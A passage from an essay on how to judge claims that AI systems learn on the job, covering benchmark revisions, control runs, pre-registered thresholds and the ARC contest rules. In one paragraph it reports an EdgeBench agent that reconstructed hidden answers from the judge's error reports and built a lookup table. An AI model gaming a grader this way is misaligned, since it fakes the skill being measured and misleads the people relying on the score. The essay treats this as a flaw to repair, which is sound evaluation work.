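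Continual Learning Bench's main strength as evidence is that it included a control run from the beginning. But a formula for learning gain doesn't determine how large a gain counts as learning on the job.

EBR-bench changed the most. Epoch AI revised the benchmark's method three times in less than two months. It wrote in August that the benchmark would help it recognise continual learning, but it didn't name a score that would count as evidence of it.

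| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Added the two-playthrough control run and told models that an expert had completed 20 objectives |
| 11 August | Tested each model with two compaction settings and reported the better score |
| 21 August | Told models more clearly that they had to discover the objectives |
| 22 September | Banned one card and went back to a single compaction setting for most models |

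Most of these changes came before Astra and had good reasons, and Epoch AI documented each one, but they make some comparisons unreliable. If Astra beats a model tested in July, part of the difference could come from the new instructions. The rule of 11 August favours older models, because they kept the better of two noisy results, which tends to be too high. The most reliable comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which also have scores from the September version.

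EdgeBench had a control run on only 17 of its tasks, and the Continual Learning Exam has no published one.

### When a test should change

Changing a test after a high score is sometimes right, even though it can look like the reverse of declaring after the fact that the test was right all along. If designers leave a loophole open, every later model can use it, and the scores soon reflect little else. Leaving the test unchanged would protect the old scores but defeat the test's purpose.

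A benchmark's designers should be able to defend a change to it without knowing who scored well. One EdgeBench agent reconstructed the hidden answers from the judge's error reports. Its method could be seen in the logs, and the lookup table it built was useless for any other problem. Being able to recover the answers this way was a fault that would have justified a repair even if the agent's score had been low.

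The card ban in EBR-bench is harder to judge, because the strategy that used the card was legal. Epoch AI's checks on other models and its plan to keep testing with the card allowed are good precautions. Regularly publishing both scores would be better still, because readers who think that finding the card was a form of learning could use the score with the card allowed.

Designers can also announce in advance how they will look for loopholes. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he would run public competitions to attract people who might find shortcuts, and that he would keep adding puzzles. He held the first competition in 2020. After such an announcement, a revision looks much less like a reaction to an unwelcome result.

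### What an advance commitment would contain

An advance commitment is a dated, public statement of which results would count as evidence for or against the claim that AI systems can now learn on the job. The table gives an invented example for a test like the 40 database questions in Continual Learning Bench.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The system's average learning gain is at least as large as the median engineer's |
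| Control run | The same system answers with its memory wiped before each question, in as many runs as the main test |
| Fixed harness | The testers publish the software version, reasoning setting and token limit beforehand |
| Unseen tasks | Three private databases, built after the model's training ended |
| Human baseline | Twenty engineers new to the databases, including any who give up |
| Results against arrival | A gain below half the median engineer's, or one that is just as large with notes from the wrong database |

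The threshold and the human baseline depend on each other. Without human scores, a threshold of 50% or 80% is a guess about what matters at work. The engineers should also have their own control group. Researchers can't wipe a person's memory, but they could give the last ten questions to a second group who haven't seen the first thirty.

The harness needs to be held constant because small choices can change a score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had altered several figures in its launch post within a day. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the mathematics score OpenAI gave for Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Not every change favoured Astra, and OpenAI said it was correcting its estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that such shifts are common just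 before a launch, and that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

OpenAI also states in its post that its reported scores are the highest across levels of reasoning effort. That is reasonable in advertising, but a commitment should name one level, because otherwise a model gets several chances to pass.

Testing many models creates the same problem. If the false alarm rate is 5% per model and researchers test six models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. They could require any passing model to pass again on a new set of databases.

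The notes from the wrong database work like a placebo. If a system does as well with them as with notes from the right database, it may have learned the format of the questions or benefited from a longer prompt. You can't detect this by running the system with an empty memory.

The last row matters because a claim that no result could contradict tells us little. Karl Popper criticized Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis because their supporters could explain anything that happened, whereas relativity made predictions that might have failed. In the invented commitment, a gain between half the engineers' median and the full median counts neither for nor against the claim. Researchers should state such an inconclusive range in advance, so that neither side can later cite a result within it as support.

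A commitment like this has drawbacks. A fixed harness can handicap a model that learns in an unusual way, and a threshold chosen today may seem unreasonable in a year. The designers can still run extra tests and change their minds, as long as they report the extra results separately from the one they promised.

### Who has come closest?

The rules of the 2024 ARC contest contain several of the six parts. They set a threshold of 85%, used private puzzles, and limited every entry to one graphics chip for up to 12 hours with no internet access. There was also a weak human baseline, Chollet's statement that average people scored about 85%. A day after the launch, Knoop admitted that the published human results came from an easier set of puzzles, and he called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The rules had no control run, and because they existed to award a prize, they didn't need to state what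 a failure would show.

In the o3 post, ARC Prize also offered a test for AGI itself, saying people will know it has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion was stated in advance, but it leaves open who has to try to create such tasks, how hard and for how long.

By mid-August 2026, Epoch AI had most of the parts for EBR-bench, including a control run and a study of human players, in which it labelled a level of 15 objectives "expert performance". If it had also announced a similar level for models' learning scores before Astra's release, the benchmark's autumn results would have been a proper test of a prediction.

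Forecasting questions are another natural place to make a commitment, because the writer has to explain how the question will resolve before betting starts. To turn Douglas's prediction for 2026 into one, someone would first have to define a "satisfying" solution.
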